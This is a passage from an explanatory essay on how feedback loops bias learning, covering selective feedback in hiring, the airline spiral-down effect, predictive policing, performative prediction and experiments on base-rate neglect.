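| 20% | 20% | 24% | 30% | 37% |
| 60% | 60% | 66% | 73% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 89% | 92% |

A manager with no skill and a strong pool of applicants has a hit rate of 80%, while a skilled manager with a weak pool and very high standards has a hit rate of only 37%. A firm that promotes managers for their hit rates therefore tends to promote those with the best applicants.

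Einhorn and Hogarth also discuss why people fail to notice the empty cells. They cite experiments by the psychologist William Estes, in which people who watched simulated opinion polls remembered outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. To turn a frequency into a probability, people must also attend to the times when the event did not happen, which they tend to neglect. A manager who remembers frequencies can recall 24 successes after one year and 48 after two, although the hit rate has not changed.

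Their formal model combined the validity of a person's judgment with the base rate, the acceptance rate and treatment effects. It produced overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. It shows that experience can mislead people in this way, but it can't show how many real managers work under those conditions.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

Under selective feedback, a manager who overrates an applicant hires them and discovers the mistake, but a manager who underrates an applicant rejects them and the mistake goes uncorrected. Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry "the hot stove effect" in a 2001 paper, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

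The asymmetry can produce a systematic bias even when every observation is fair. Suppose 60% of the graduates of some college would succeed at a firm, and many managers, none of them prejudiced against the college, each hire two. If both fail, the manager never hires from the college again. Otherwise the manager keeps hiring its graduates for years and learns the true rate. Both hires fail for 16% of managers, who go on believing that none of the college's graduates would succeed. Both succeed for 36%, who are far too optimistic at first but correct their estimate as they keep hiring. The average estimate across all managers is eventually 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 0%, or about 50%.

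This bias can occur without complete avoidance. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who only choose an option less often after a bad experience. A manager who cuts hiring from the college from ten people a year to one still receives some evidence, but needs ten years to collect what a more optimistic manager collects in one. At any given time, therefore, more unfavourable errors than favourable ones remain uncorrected.

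### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a 2007 experiment by Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist that tested what people assume about outcomes they don't see. Sixty-four people had to pick out profitable companies using four cues, such as the number of staff. Each cue ran from 0 to 10, the cues had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of the companies were profitable. Half of the participants made 120 training decisions and saw the outcome every time. The others made 240 and saw outcomes only for the companies they selected, so anyone who selected half of them saw as many outcomes as the first group. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

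In this test, people trained with full feedback selected 52% of the companies, very close to the true share of profitable ones. Those trained with selective feedback selected 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 41%. Even if every company they selected was profitable, they turned away about a third of the profitable ones.

Elwin and colleagues called their explanation for this constructivist coding. When people see no outcome, they remember the one they expected, so they remember a company they rejected as unprofitable. A model that learned this way selected 34% of the companies after selective feedback and 48% after full feedback, close to the participants' own rates.

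People who ignored the missing outcomes would probably make the opposite mistake. The modestly skilled manager accepts 30 of 100 applicants and sees 22 succeed. In fact, 60% of all applicants are good, but the manager would estimate 73% by ignoring the rejected applicants and 22% by counting them all as failures.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated how filling in unseen outcomes can make people steadily more selective. The simulated decision maker accepts every case that looks better than some cutoff, and after each mistake moves the cutoff towards that case. Accepting a bad case therefore raises the cutoff, and rejecting a good one lowers it. With full feedback, these corrections balance and the cutoff settles at the best level. With selective feedback, a decision maker who assumes that every rejection was right only ever raises the cutoff, which keeps rising until no accepted case turns out bad.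 Moving the cutoff less after each mistake weakens this drift.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation could reproduce the 33% with many combinations of skill, speed of adjustment and confidence in past rejections, so the experiment doesn't establish which combination describes people. In all of these combinations, the simulated decision maker underestimated how many good cases they had rejected, but didn't always assume there were none. So people probably fill in the outcomes they don't see too pessimistically, though perhaps less pessimistically than the original explanation implies.

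### When selective feedback did little harm

Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, tested base rates of 20%, 50% and 80% good cases, whereas Elwin and colleagues had kept the rate at 50%. Some participants got selective feedback, seeing an outcome only when they accepted a case, as in hiring. People did best with full feedback, but after 300 trials the difference was small. At base rates of 50% and 80%, people with selective feedback still accepted fewer cases than those with full feedback. At 20%, they ended up accepting about as many but took longer to get there.

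The result at the low base rate makes sense if people assume that rejected applicants would have failed. When four in five applicants would fail, that assumption is usually correct.

It is less obvious how people can accept far too few cases and still perform nearly as well. Ghaffarzadegan's set-up offers a possible answer. Suppose half the applicants are good, and that good applicants score one standard deviation higher on the manager's impression than bad ones. This table compares the best cutoff with one that is half a standard deviation too high, which happens to give the acceptance rate that Elwin and colleagues observed:

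| | Best cutoff | Cutoff too high |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 50% | 33% |
| Decisions that are correct | 69% | 67% |
| Good applicants rejected | 31% | 50% |
| Accepted applicants who succeed | 69% | 76% |

The higher cutoff lowers accuracy by only two points, because the manager avoids almost as many bad hires as they lose good ones. That is a small loss if both errors matter equally, but good applicants are much worse off, since half of them are now rejected instead of fewer than a third. Meanwhile, the success rate among the people hired rises by seven points, so a manager who checks only those people will conclude that stricter standards have improved their judgment.

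### Accepting some applicants at random

Hiring a few rejected applicants at random would supply the missing data on how they perform. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can spot good tippers and gives them better service, which may itself bring in the tips. To find out, he would have to give some expected good tippers poor service and some expected poor tippers good service. If his judgment was sound, he would lose money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people would run such an experiment even if they understood the problem.

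When a firm tests a manager's judgment by hiring some of the people the manager rejected, the number of extra failures depends on how good the manager is. Suppose the firm hires 30 people a year and fills six of the places at random from the rejected candidates. If 80% of the manager's choices succeed and 60% of the random hires do, it takes 28 random hires for the gap to reach two standard errors. That means almost five years and about six extra failures, which may be acceptable in a sales team but not among surgeons. If the gap is only ten points, it takes 100 random hires, almost 17 years and ten extra failures. If the manager has no skill, the random hires do as well as the others, so the experiment adds few if any failures.

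The random hires must also get the same training as everyone else, from trainers who don't know which hires were chosen at random. Otherwise the trainers could repeat the waiter's mistake and give less help to the people they expect to do badly.

Stewart and colleagues provide some indirect support for random sampling. Their partial feedback condition presumably showed outcomes on some trials regardless of the participant's decision. At base rates of 50% and 80%, it worked nearly as well as full feedback. Losing outcomes seems to do much less damage when the loss doesn't depend on one's own decisions. At a base rate of 20%, however, participants with partial feedback learned more slowly and still seemed to be improving after 500 trials.

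Random choice is a crude way to explore. Computer scientists call the missing outcomes selective labels, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates them to bandit problems, in which a gambler learns only about the slot machine they play and must weigh winning now against gaining information for later plays. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies this idea to an algorithm that screens résumés, giving some weight to what a firm would learn from an interview. An ideal test would have assigned screening methods at random, but the researchers had only archival data, with hiring and offer outcomes for the applicants the firm had interviewed. They therefore had to estimate the benefit of exploring without seeing many of the outcomes it would have revealed.

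### Following up the rejected

A firm could instead ask rejected applicants, a year or two later, how their careers are going. This costs little compared with hiring them, but some will not answer, and success at another employer may mean something different from success at the firm.

Following up on rejected applicants can also make the illusion of skill worse. In the original example, the firm's training raised the success rate of its hires to 80%. If the 70 rejected applicants went to similar jobs without such training, 42 of them, or 60%, would succeed. A manager with no skill would then appear to have picked people who were 20 points better than the rest. Follow-up removes the selective feedback but not the treatment effect, whereas hiring at random and training all hires equally removes both.

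### Statistical correction

The cheapest remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from existing records, but without further assumptions those estimates are very imprecise. If 24 of 30 trained hires succeeded and nobody knows how the other 70 applicants would have done, the share of all 100 who would succeed after training could be anything from 24% to 94%. Continuing to hire the same way will not narrow that range.

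*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) narrows the gap left by unseen outcomes with a model that estimates them and learns from both the estimates and the real outcomes. Its procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between filling in the missing outcomes using the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. Participants in the experiment by Elwin and colleagues also filled in missing outcomes, but they seem to have treated their own verdicts as facts. A statistical model can use probabilities instead, counting a rejected applicant as, say, 55% likely to have succeeded. These probabilities are only as good as the assumptions about why the manager rejected people. The paper lists medical testing, child welfare, credit and wildlife conservation among the fields with the same problem.

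Those assumptions can fail. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who requires higher predicted productivity from African American applicants than from white ones. An algorithm trained on this manager's hires can favour African American applicants instead of inheriting the prejudice. Suppose that, among applicants of both races with the same résumé, half interview well and succeed 80% of the time, and half interview badly and succeed 40% of the time. The manager hires all the white applicants but only the African American applicants who interviewed well. If the data omit the interviews, the algorithm learns a success rate of 60% for white applicants and 80% for African American ones, although the two groups are equally good. Someone who assumed that the algorithm had inherited the manager's prejudice, and adjusted its predictions to favour African American applicants, would increase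 the error.

The analysis also assumes that the manager hires at least a few people of every kind. If the manager has never hired a certain kind of applicant, a model can only extrapolate from other applicants. If the firm then lets the model choose whom to hire and retrains it on the results, the model's own rejections create new gaps in the data, much as an airline booking system can restrict the sales it learns from.

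## An airline booking system that learns from its own restrictions

Airlines sell seats in the same cabin at different fares, and they use sales on past flights to decide how many cheap seats to offer on later ones. Like hiring records, these sales records have gaps, because they leave out people who wanted a ticket that wasn't on sale. A more serious problem is that the airline's restrictions affect which ticket a traveller buys, so a forecast can alter the sales that the airline later uses to check it.

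Suppose a discount ticket costs £100 and a full-fare ticket £400. Selling a seat at a discount now earns £100 for certain. Holding it back earns £400 if someone later pays full fare for it, and nothing if nobody does. Holding it back is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a full-fare sale is above 100/400, or 25%. Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, published this rule in 1972. Airlines call the number of seats they hold back the protection level, ℓ, and Littlewood's rule sets it so that

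P(full-fare demand > ℓ) = discount fare / full fare.

If full-fare demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40, the airline should protect 30 seats, because there is a 25% chance that more than 30 people will want full-fare tickets. It sells discount tickets until only those 30 seats are left.

The rule assumes that full-fare demand doesn't depend on what else is on sale. This is reasonable if each traveller only ever buys one type of ticket and the discount travellers book first. But many people buy a discount ticket if they can and pay full fare otherwise, so their demand for full-fare tickets depends on whether discount tickets are available.

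### Five updates to a forecast

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives an example in which every flight has 60 seats and 50 interested travellers. All 50 would pay the full fare of £400, but each buys a £100 ticket if one is available. In a simplified version, the airline forecasts that full-fare demand will equal full-fare sales on the previous flight, and reserves that many seats at full fare. It starts by reserving all 60, which maximises its revenue.

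| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 50 | £20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | £17,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 | £14,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 20 | £11,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 10 | £8,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 0 | £5,000 |

Revenue has fallen by three quarters after five updates, although the travellers haven't changed. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this process, in which wrong assumptions about customers drive down full-fare sales, protection levels and revenue. The process is a clear case of amplification, since the feedback has created a large bias where there was none.

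Checking the forecasts against sales would not reveal the problem. The forecast of 50 for the second flight is correct, because 50 people would pay full fare. But the airline sells only 40 full-fare tickets, so the forecast looks ten too high, as do the next four. From the seventh flight onwards, the airline forecasts no full-fare sales and makes none, so the measured error is zero even though the forecast is now furthest below demand.

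Using more data only slows the decline. In Eijken's own version, the airline keeps every past sales figure and applies Littlewood's rule to the whole record. The forecast then summarises the recorded data exactly, but it still falls in steps of ten. Before each step, the new low figures must outnumber all the earlier, higher ones by three to one. Revenue falls to £5,000 on flight 257, after more than eight months of daily flights.

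### When the spiral occurs

The example has ten more seats than travellers, and those spare seats cause the decline. With c seats, d flexible travellers and ℓ protected seats, the first c − ℓ travellers take the discount tickets. The number left to pay full fare is

d − (c − ℓ) = ℓ − (c − d),

so recorded demand is always below the protection level by the number of spare seats. If there are exactly as many travellers as seats, the protection level stays wherever it started. If there are more travellers than seats, and the airline also counts the people it turns away, the protection level rises until everyone pays full fare. An airline that counts only ticket sales would miss those extra people, and its protection level would not move.

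Cooper and colleagues also considered demand that varies at random. In one version, recorded full-fare demand follows a normal distribution centred on the current protection level. The protection level then spirals down if the discount fare is more than half the full fare, and up if it is less. In the first case, Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than average full-fare demand, so each update tends to start from a lower number. Eijken notes that discount fares are often more than half the full fare. Cooper and colleagues accepted that a normal distribution is unrealistic, but people in the field had often used one.

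An earlier conference version of the paper, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), compares updating a wrong model with leaving it alone. In its example, a plane has 100 seats and a discount ticket costs 70% of the full fare. The airline believes that about 75 travellers who want only discount tickets book first, followed by about 75 who want only full-fare tickets. In fact, about 50 want only discount tickets, the next 50 will buy either, and the last 50 want only full-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95 seats, but the airline's model gives 70. Repeatedly updating the protection level from sales leads the airline to the worst possible level. By a rough calculation, the airline would earn the equivalent of 91 full fares per flight if it never updated, and eventually about 70 if it did.

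### Forecasting what travellers would do

A better learning method does not help if it makes the same assumption about customers. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization* (2000), van Ryzin and McGill proved that an airline could reach the best protection levels by adjusting them directly according to how often certain groups of seats filled up. Their proof assumes that demand for each fare is independent of demand for the others. The airline in the example by Kleywegt and colleagues also used a stochastic approximation method, but its customers switched between fares.

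Later models estimate the probability that a customer will choose each ticket, given the tickets on sale. A simpler correction keeps the usual rule but accounts for the fact that some customers will buy a more expensive ticket when the cheap ones run out. Eijken simulated this correction and found that it weakened the spiral but did not end it. He also warns against judging a method only by whether it prevents the spiral, since some methods that do so earn little revenue.

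Any such model needs data on what people do when discount tickets are unavailable, which the airline won't have if it always offers plenty of them. It could collect this data by closing discount sales on a few randomly chosen flights. In the example, doing this on one flight would reveal all 50 full-fare customers and earn £15,000 more than usual. On a route with many travellers who can't afford the full fare, the test would cost money.

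### Patrols that add to the crime record

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. The patrols then discover crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which enter the data for the next forecast. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied this loop using drug crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm mostly sent police to places that were already over-represented in the records.

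Lum and Isaac then simulated a year in which patrols raised recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between the algorithm's predicted crime rates for targeted and untargeted places kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols raised recorded crime by that much, but not how much they actually raise it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in area A and black balls those in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

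If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the urn's starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely. If the daily chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols.

That result is less alarming than it sounds because it can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal numbers of records, the urn's average behaviour implies that the total must grow more than a billionfold before B gets 90% of patrols. The process is much faster when old records drop out, because new ones then carry more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimated drug crime rates for two areas of Oakland, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went to an area with only 57% of their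 combined crime. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

The proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. When crime rates are equal, both areas then add records at the same speed, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This requires no change to the software, and in simulations it brought patrols close to the correct shares. However, it wastes data, since the police would ignore 82% of the crimes they discover in this example. Giving each record a smaller weight in heavily patrolled areas would apply the same principle without discarding any records. Either correction may fail if police discover crime more readily in some places than in others.

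A common objection to the Oakland study is that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that even representative data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began directing patrols. That second point depends on patrols adding crimes to the record, which they probably do much more for drug possession than for burglary, since victims usually report burglaries themselves.

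*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a randomised trial in Los Angeles that used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. It compared days when officers followed the algorithm's map with days when they followed a human analyst's. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas the algorithm had marked, but arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler had helped write the paper describing PredPol's algorithm, but the random assignment makes this good evidence about the algorithm's immediate effects. It is weaker evidence about a loop that builds up over months. Both kinds of day took place in the same police divisions, so any distortion in the crime records could affect both maps. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism about such systems might be warranted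 if they used arrests, or crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Researchers call a forecast "performative" when it influences its own outcome. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, may have been an example. It overpredicted flu from 2011 to 2014, and Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which prompted healthy people to look up flu.

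Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would change the economy and so become wrong. But in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication.

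Medical forecasts can fail this condition. Suppose that 30% of patients with a disease die without intensive care and 10% die with it, and that doctors provide it whenever the predicted risk is at least 20%. A forecast of 30% leads to treatment, and 10% of patients die. A model retrained on those patients predicts 10%, so doctors stop providing intensive care and deaths return to 30%. No forecast can be right, because the death rate falls from 30% to 10% once the forecast reaches 20%. To avoid this, the hospital has to predict patients' risk of dying without intensive care, which requires records of who received it and evidence from comparable patients who didn't.

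In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges. In the simplest case, the outcome is s + bf, where f is the forecast, s is the part the forecast does not affect, and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is between −1 and 1, a forecaster who uses each outcome as the next forecast approaches s/(1 − b). With s = 10 and b = 0.5, forecasts starting at zero go to 10, 15 and 17.5, approaching 20. If b is above 1, the forecasts generally move ever further from s/(1 − b), and if b is below −1, they swing above and below it by growing amounts. The general theorem also requires the data to respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the model's loss rises away from its minimum.

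In the airline example, full-fare sales are ℓ − 10, so b is exactly 1. No forecast can remain stable until the protection level reaches zero, where it can't fall any further.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They compare this to an echo chamber, since the data give no reason to change the model but don't show how another model would perform. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

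A version of their example shows how this can happen. A forecaster chooses f between −1 and 1, and the outcome is 0.75f. The loss is half the squared forecast error minus half the squared outcome, so it rewards both accurate forecasts and outcomes far from zero. Retraining treats the outcomes as fixed, so it only reduces the error. Forecasts that start at 1 fall to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually approach zero. The error disappears there, but the loss is 0, the highest possible. The original forecast of 1 missed by 0.25 but had a lower loss of −0.25.

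*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proved that retraining can converge even when feedback is very strong, if it includes a large enough penalty on large predictions. In the simplest case, the predictions approach a fixed multiple of whatever the model does not influence, such as a video's quality when a platform predicts how long people will watch it. In the airline's case, the part of the sales figures that the forecast does not affect is −10, so a penalty would only bring the protection level to zero sooner.

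Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback if it is linear and does not change over time. The airline protected 60 seats, then 50, then 40. Dividing the second change by the first gives b = 1, which suggests that the airline loses one full-fare sale for each seat it stops protecting. But full-fare sales would have followed the same path if ten bargain hunters had replaced ten full-fare travellers on each flight. To tell the two explanations apart, the airline would have to protect more seats again and see whether full-fare sales recovered.

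## An experiment with 200 rounds of feedback on base-rate neglect

An airline's forecasts affect the sales data it later learns from. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Many participants still answered incorrectly after 200 rounds of accurate feedback, even though the question required only simple arithmetic and nothing they did affected the feedback.

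The question concerned 100 projects, 15 of them successes and 85 failures. In each round a computer picked a project at random and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time. Participants stated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and the chance if it was negative. They then saw the test result and learned whether the project was a success. A list on the screen showed the results of every earlier round. Participants could earn $25 on top of a $10 fee, under a rule that rewarded honest answers.

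### Why the answer is 41%

Imagine that the computer tests all 100 projects. Of the 15 successes, 12 test positive. Of the 85 failures, 17 also test positive, because the test is wrong 20% of the time. That makes 29 positive tests, and only 12 of them belong to successes. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 41%.

The other 71 projects test negative, and three of them are successes, so the answer for a negative test is 4%.

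Most people say 80% and 20% instead. They take the accuracy of the test as the answer and ignore the base rate, the 15% of projects that succeed. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky found it in 1972 with the same numbers. In their problem, a witness identifies the taxi in a hit-and-run accident as green, in a city where 85% of taxis are blue. Esponda and colleagues reviewed the many later studies in their *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning* and found none that gave people both the figures and repeated feedback on the same problem.

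### What 200 rounds achieved

Sixty-four students were told the 15% base rate and the test's 80% accuracy at the start. In the first round, 56% of them answered 80% for a positive test and 20% for a negative one, and fewer than 5% gave the correct answers. Their average belief after a positive test was 64%, 23 points above the correct 41%. It fell to 53% by round 100 and was 54% in round 200, so feedback removed less than half of the original error, with no further improvement in the second hundred rounds.

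Another 64 students did the same task without knowing either figure. Their guesses averaged 60% at first and 46% by round 200, so the students who knew less at the start ended up closer to the truth. This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments in which information about the task helped people more than outcomes did, but participants in those experiments learned directly how strongly each cue predicted the answer. The students given the two figures here still had to combine them, and most did so wrongly.

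The students who knew the figures were split, which the average of 54% does not show. By the last round, about a third of them were within ten points of the 80% and 20% answers, and about a third were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen. Those who had started at 80% and 20% ended, on average, 15 points above the group without the figures. The other students who knew the figures did about as well as that group.

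Lack of evidence explains some of the remaining error, but not the largest errors. About 59 of the 200 rounds produced a positive test. By the sample-size formula given earlier, telling 80% from 41% takes about seven positive tests, which students would see within about 25 rounds. Telling 54% from 41% takes about 57, nearly all that the students saw. Chance could reasonably explain a final estimate in the fifties, but a student who ended at 80% had seen about eight times as many positive tests as needed to tell that estimate from 41%.

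### Shaken confidence, early exits and running totals

Esponda and colleagues suspected that the figures made people too sure of their first answer, and that this confidence then stopped them from studying the results. They tested this by changing one feature of the experiment at a time. These are the average beliefs after a positive test in round 200, when the correct answer was 41%:

| | Knew the figures | Did not know the figures |
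|---|---|---|
| Original version | 54% | 46% |
| Message after round one that the answers were wrong | 43% | – |
| Running summary of results | 44% | 41% |

The message did not give the right answers or say whether the participant's answers were too high or too low. Yet people who had started at 80% and 20% reached 45% on average, not significantly different from the 41% that everyone else in that version reached. So people who neglect base rates can learn from outcomes. But the message may have done more than lower their confidence. It also told them that 80% was wrong, so anyone who believed it needed a new number and could get one from the list of past results.

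In another version, people could lock in their answers at any time, and the computer would repeat those answers for the remaining rounds. Locking in did not let them leave early. Half of those who knew the figures locked in within 20 rounds, and only 4% watched all 200. Among those who did not know the figures, 6% locked in within 20 rounds and 31% watched all 200.

Stopping early can be reasonable, since someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly in the first round had nothing left to learn. People who began with base-rate neglect stopped slightly later than others who knew the figures. Twelve of them kept the same wrong answers throughout, although on average they did not lock in their answers until round 61. By then a typical participant would have seen about 18 positive tests, of which seven were successes, while a rate of 80% implies 14, but these twelve apparently never added up the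 results.

The running summary showed participants how often each combination of test and result had occurred, and what percentage of projects had succeeded after a positive test. Every 20 rounds, they had to enter these numbers themselves to prove that they had read them. With this summary, the people who knew the figures did almost as well as those who did not. Calibration feedback helped the mock lawyers in Sieck and Arkes's experiments much less, but it consisted of charts showing how overconfident they were, whereas the summary contained the answer. Even so, 8% of the people who knew the figures began and ended with answers of 80% and 20%.

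### How much was confidence and how much inattention

To compare the two causes, Esponda and colleagues used a simple model of learning. A person starts with a belief p₀ and holds it as firmly as if it rested on η past outcomes. They then see n outcomes, of which a share f are successes, but they register only a fraction σ of them. Their new belief is

(η p₀ + σ n f) / (η + σ n).

A confident person who pays attention and an unsure person who barely looks can move by exactly the same amount, so the original experiment could not separate η from σ. Esponda and colleagues therefore assumed that people with the running summary registered everything (σ = 1), and estimated η from them. They then used that η to estimate σ for the people who had to keep count themselves. For positive tests, they found:

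| | Weight of the first belief (η) | Share of outcomes registered (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the figures | 4.2 outcomes | 10% |
| Did not know the figures | 2.2 outcomes | 18% |

With 59 positive tests, the formula gives a final belief of 50.6% for people who knew the figures and 44.3% for people who did not, both a little below the real averages. If the people who knew the figures had kept their confidence but registered 18% of outcomes, the formula would give 47.5%, closing about half of the gap between the two groups. The other half comes from their greater confidence and slightly higher starting point. This fits Esponda and colleagues' conclusion that confidence and inattention mattered about equally.

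Confidence and inattention are not independent causes. These participants gave their initial belief only as much weight as four outcomes, so they would have reached 43% despite their confidence if they had registered all 59 positive tests. Their confidence had a lasting effect because they registered so little of the feedback, and Esponda and colleagues argue that confidence also caused this inattention. The estimate of "attention" also includes other problems that a summary table would fix, such as poor memory.

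### A new problem and a vote

People can match a frequency without understanding why their first answer was wrong. To check for this, Esponda and colleagues first gave both original groups more feedback, now summarised, until almost everyone was close to the correct answers. They then gave everyone the figures for a new problem, in which 95% of projects succeeded and the test was 85% accurate. The correct answers were now 99% after a positive test and 77% after a negative one.

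Base-rate neglect gives answers of 85% and 15%. Among students who had known the figures in the original problem, 25% gave answers within five points of these, compared with 47% of students who were seeing such figures for the first time. Some students in the first group had therefore learned to take the base rate into account, but not fully. That group's average answers were 85% and 41%, the second of which is far below the correct 77%.

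Esponda and colleagues also tested their explanation on a different mistake, in an experiment with four versions and 130 online participants in each. A participant and a computer each voted for one of two options. Option 1 paid $6. Option 2 paid $10 if a random number from 1 to 100 was above 60 and nothing otherwise. Option 2 took effect only if both voted for it. The computer had access to the number and voted for Option 2 only when it would pay $10.

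A vote for Option 2 is safe, although it looks like a gamble. If the number is low, the computer votes for Option 1 and the participant still gets $6. If the number is high, the participant gets $10. People who miss this tend to think their choice reflects their taste for risk, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Participants voted over 99 rounds and saw what other people had earned from each option. In the last round, 57% of those who knew the rules and payments voted for Option 2, compared with 75% of those who did not. Among people whose first vote was wrong, the shares were 43% and 70%. People who knew the rules were also more confident in their first vote, at 3.8 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6.

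Esponda and colleagues then described the same options in a deliberately complicated way. Among people who knew the rules, confidence fell to 3.4 and 70% ended with the right vote, close to the 73% among those who didn't. Making the problem harder to understand had apparently helped people learn from experience. The evidence is less clear for people who started with the wrong vote, since those who knew the rules still did 12 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

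### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Unlike a forecaster whose misspecified model leaves out the truth, the participants in these experiments could have reached the right answer, and most came close with a little help.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) describes how such a forecaster's beliefs change as data accumulate. Bayesian learning ends at the true value if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the beliefs end up confined to a set of values that depends on the model, the starting beliefs and the real process. That set can contain several values, and the beliefs need not settle on any one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under suitable conditions, the beliefs gather near the possibilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from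 the truth.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast evidence builds up against a wrong belief. For an event with true probability p and a forecaster who believes q, it is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the success rate after a positive test is either 20% or 60%, and considers the two equally likely. The true rate is 41%. Then

- D(0.41, 0.20) = 0.115
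- D(0.41, 0.60) = 0.073

so on average each outcome shifts the log of the odds towards 60% by the difference, about 0.0415. After 200 positive tests the shift is 8.3, and e^8.3 is about 4,000. A direct count gives the same figure. Each success triples the odds in favour of 60%, because 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each failure halves them, because 0.4/0.8 = ½. A typical run of 82 successes and 118 failures gives odds of 3⁸²/2¹¹⁸, or about 4,000 to 1.

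The forecaster began undecided and is now nearly certain of a rate that is 19 points too high. The error became entrenched even though the forecaster used every outcome and applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout.

Luck still matters after 200 outcomes, because one more success in place of a failure multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by six. About a quarter of such forecasters would see few enough successes to favour 20% instead. After 2,000 outcomes, fewer than one in fifty would. More data brings these forecasters into agreement, but on the wrong number. They also don't always settle on the number closer to the true rate. If that rate were 39%, they would still settle on 60% rather than 20% in the long run.

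The forecaster could have corrected the error by starting with even a very small amount of doubt. If they had initially assigned a probability of one in a thousand to a 40% rate, they could have split the rest equally between 20% and 60%. A run of 82 successes in 200 favours 40% over 60% by about 2.2 million to 1, so they would have ended up favouring 40% over 60% by more than 4,000 to 1.

Inattention and misspecification therefore call for different remedies. A summary of past results helps people who have not been counting, but it does nothing for the forecaster who allows only 20% or 60%, who has already counted every result and needs another possibility to consider. That forecaster also becomes surer as results arrive, whereas the students seem to have been too sure before they saw any. Esponda and colleagues did not track confidence over the 200 rounds, so their experiment shows that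 feedback failed to correct a bias, but not whether feedback entrenched it. The 8% who stayed at 80% and 20% with the true percentages on the screen may be closer to the misspecified case. Perhaps they thought they were being asked for a calculation and that the results were irrelevant.

### When a wrong model changes the evidence

Berk's forecaster only watches, but Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory to people whose actions affect what they see. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people choose the best action given their beliefs, and their beliefs are the ones in their model that best fit the data that action produces. The best fit is again the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of people learning with a wrong model settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

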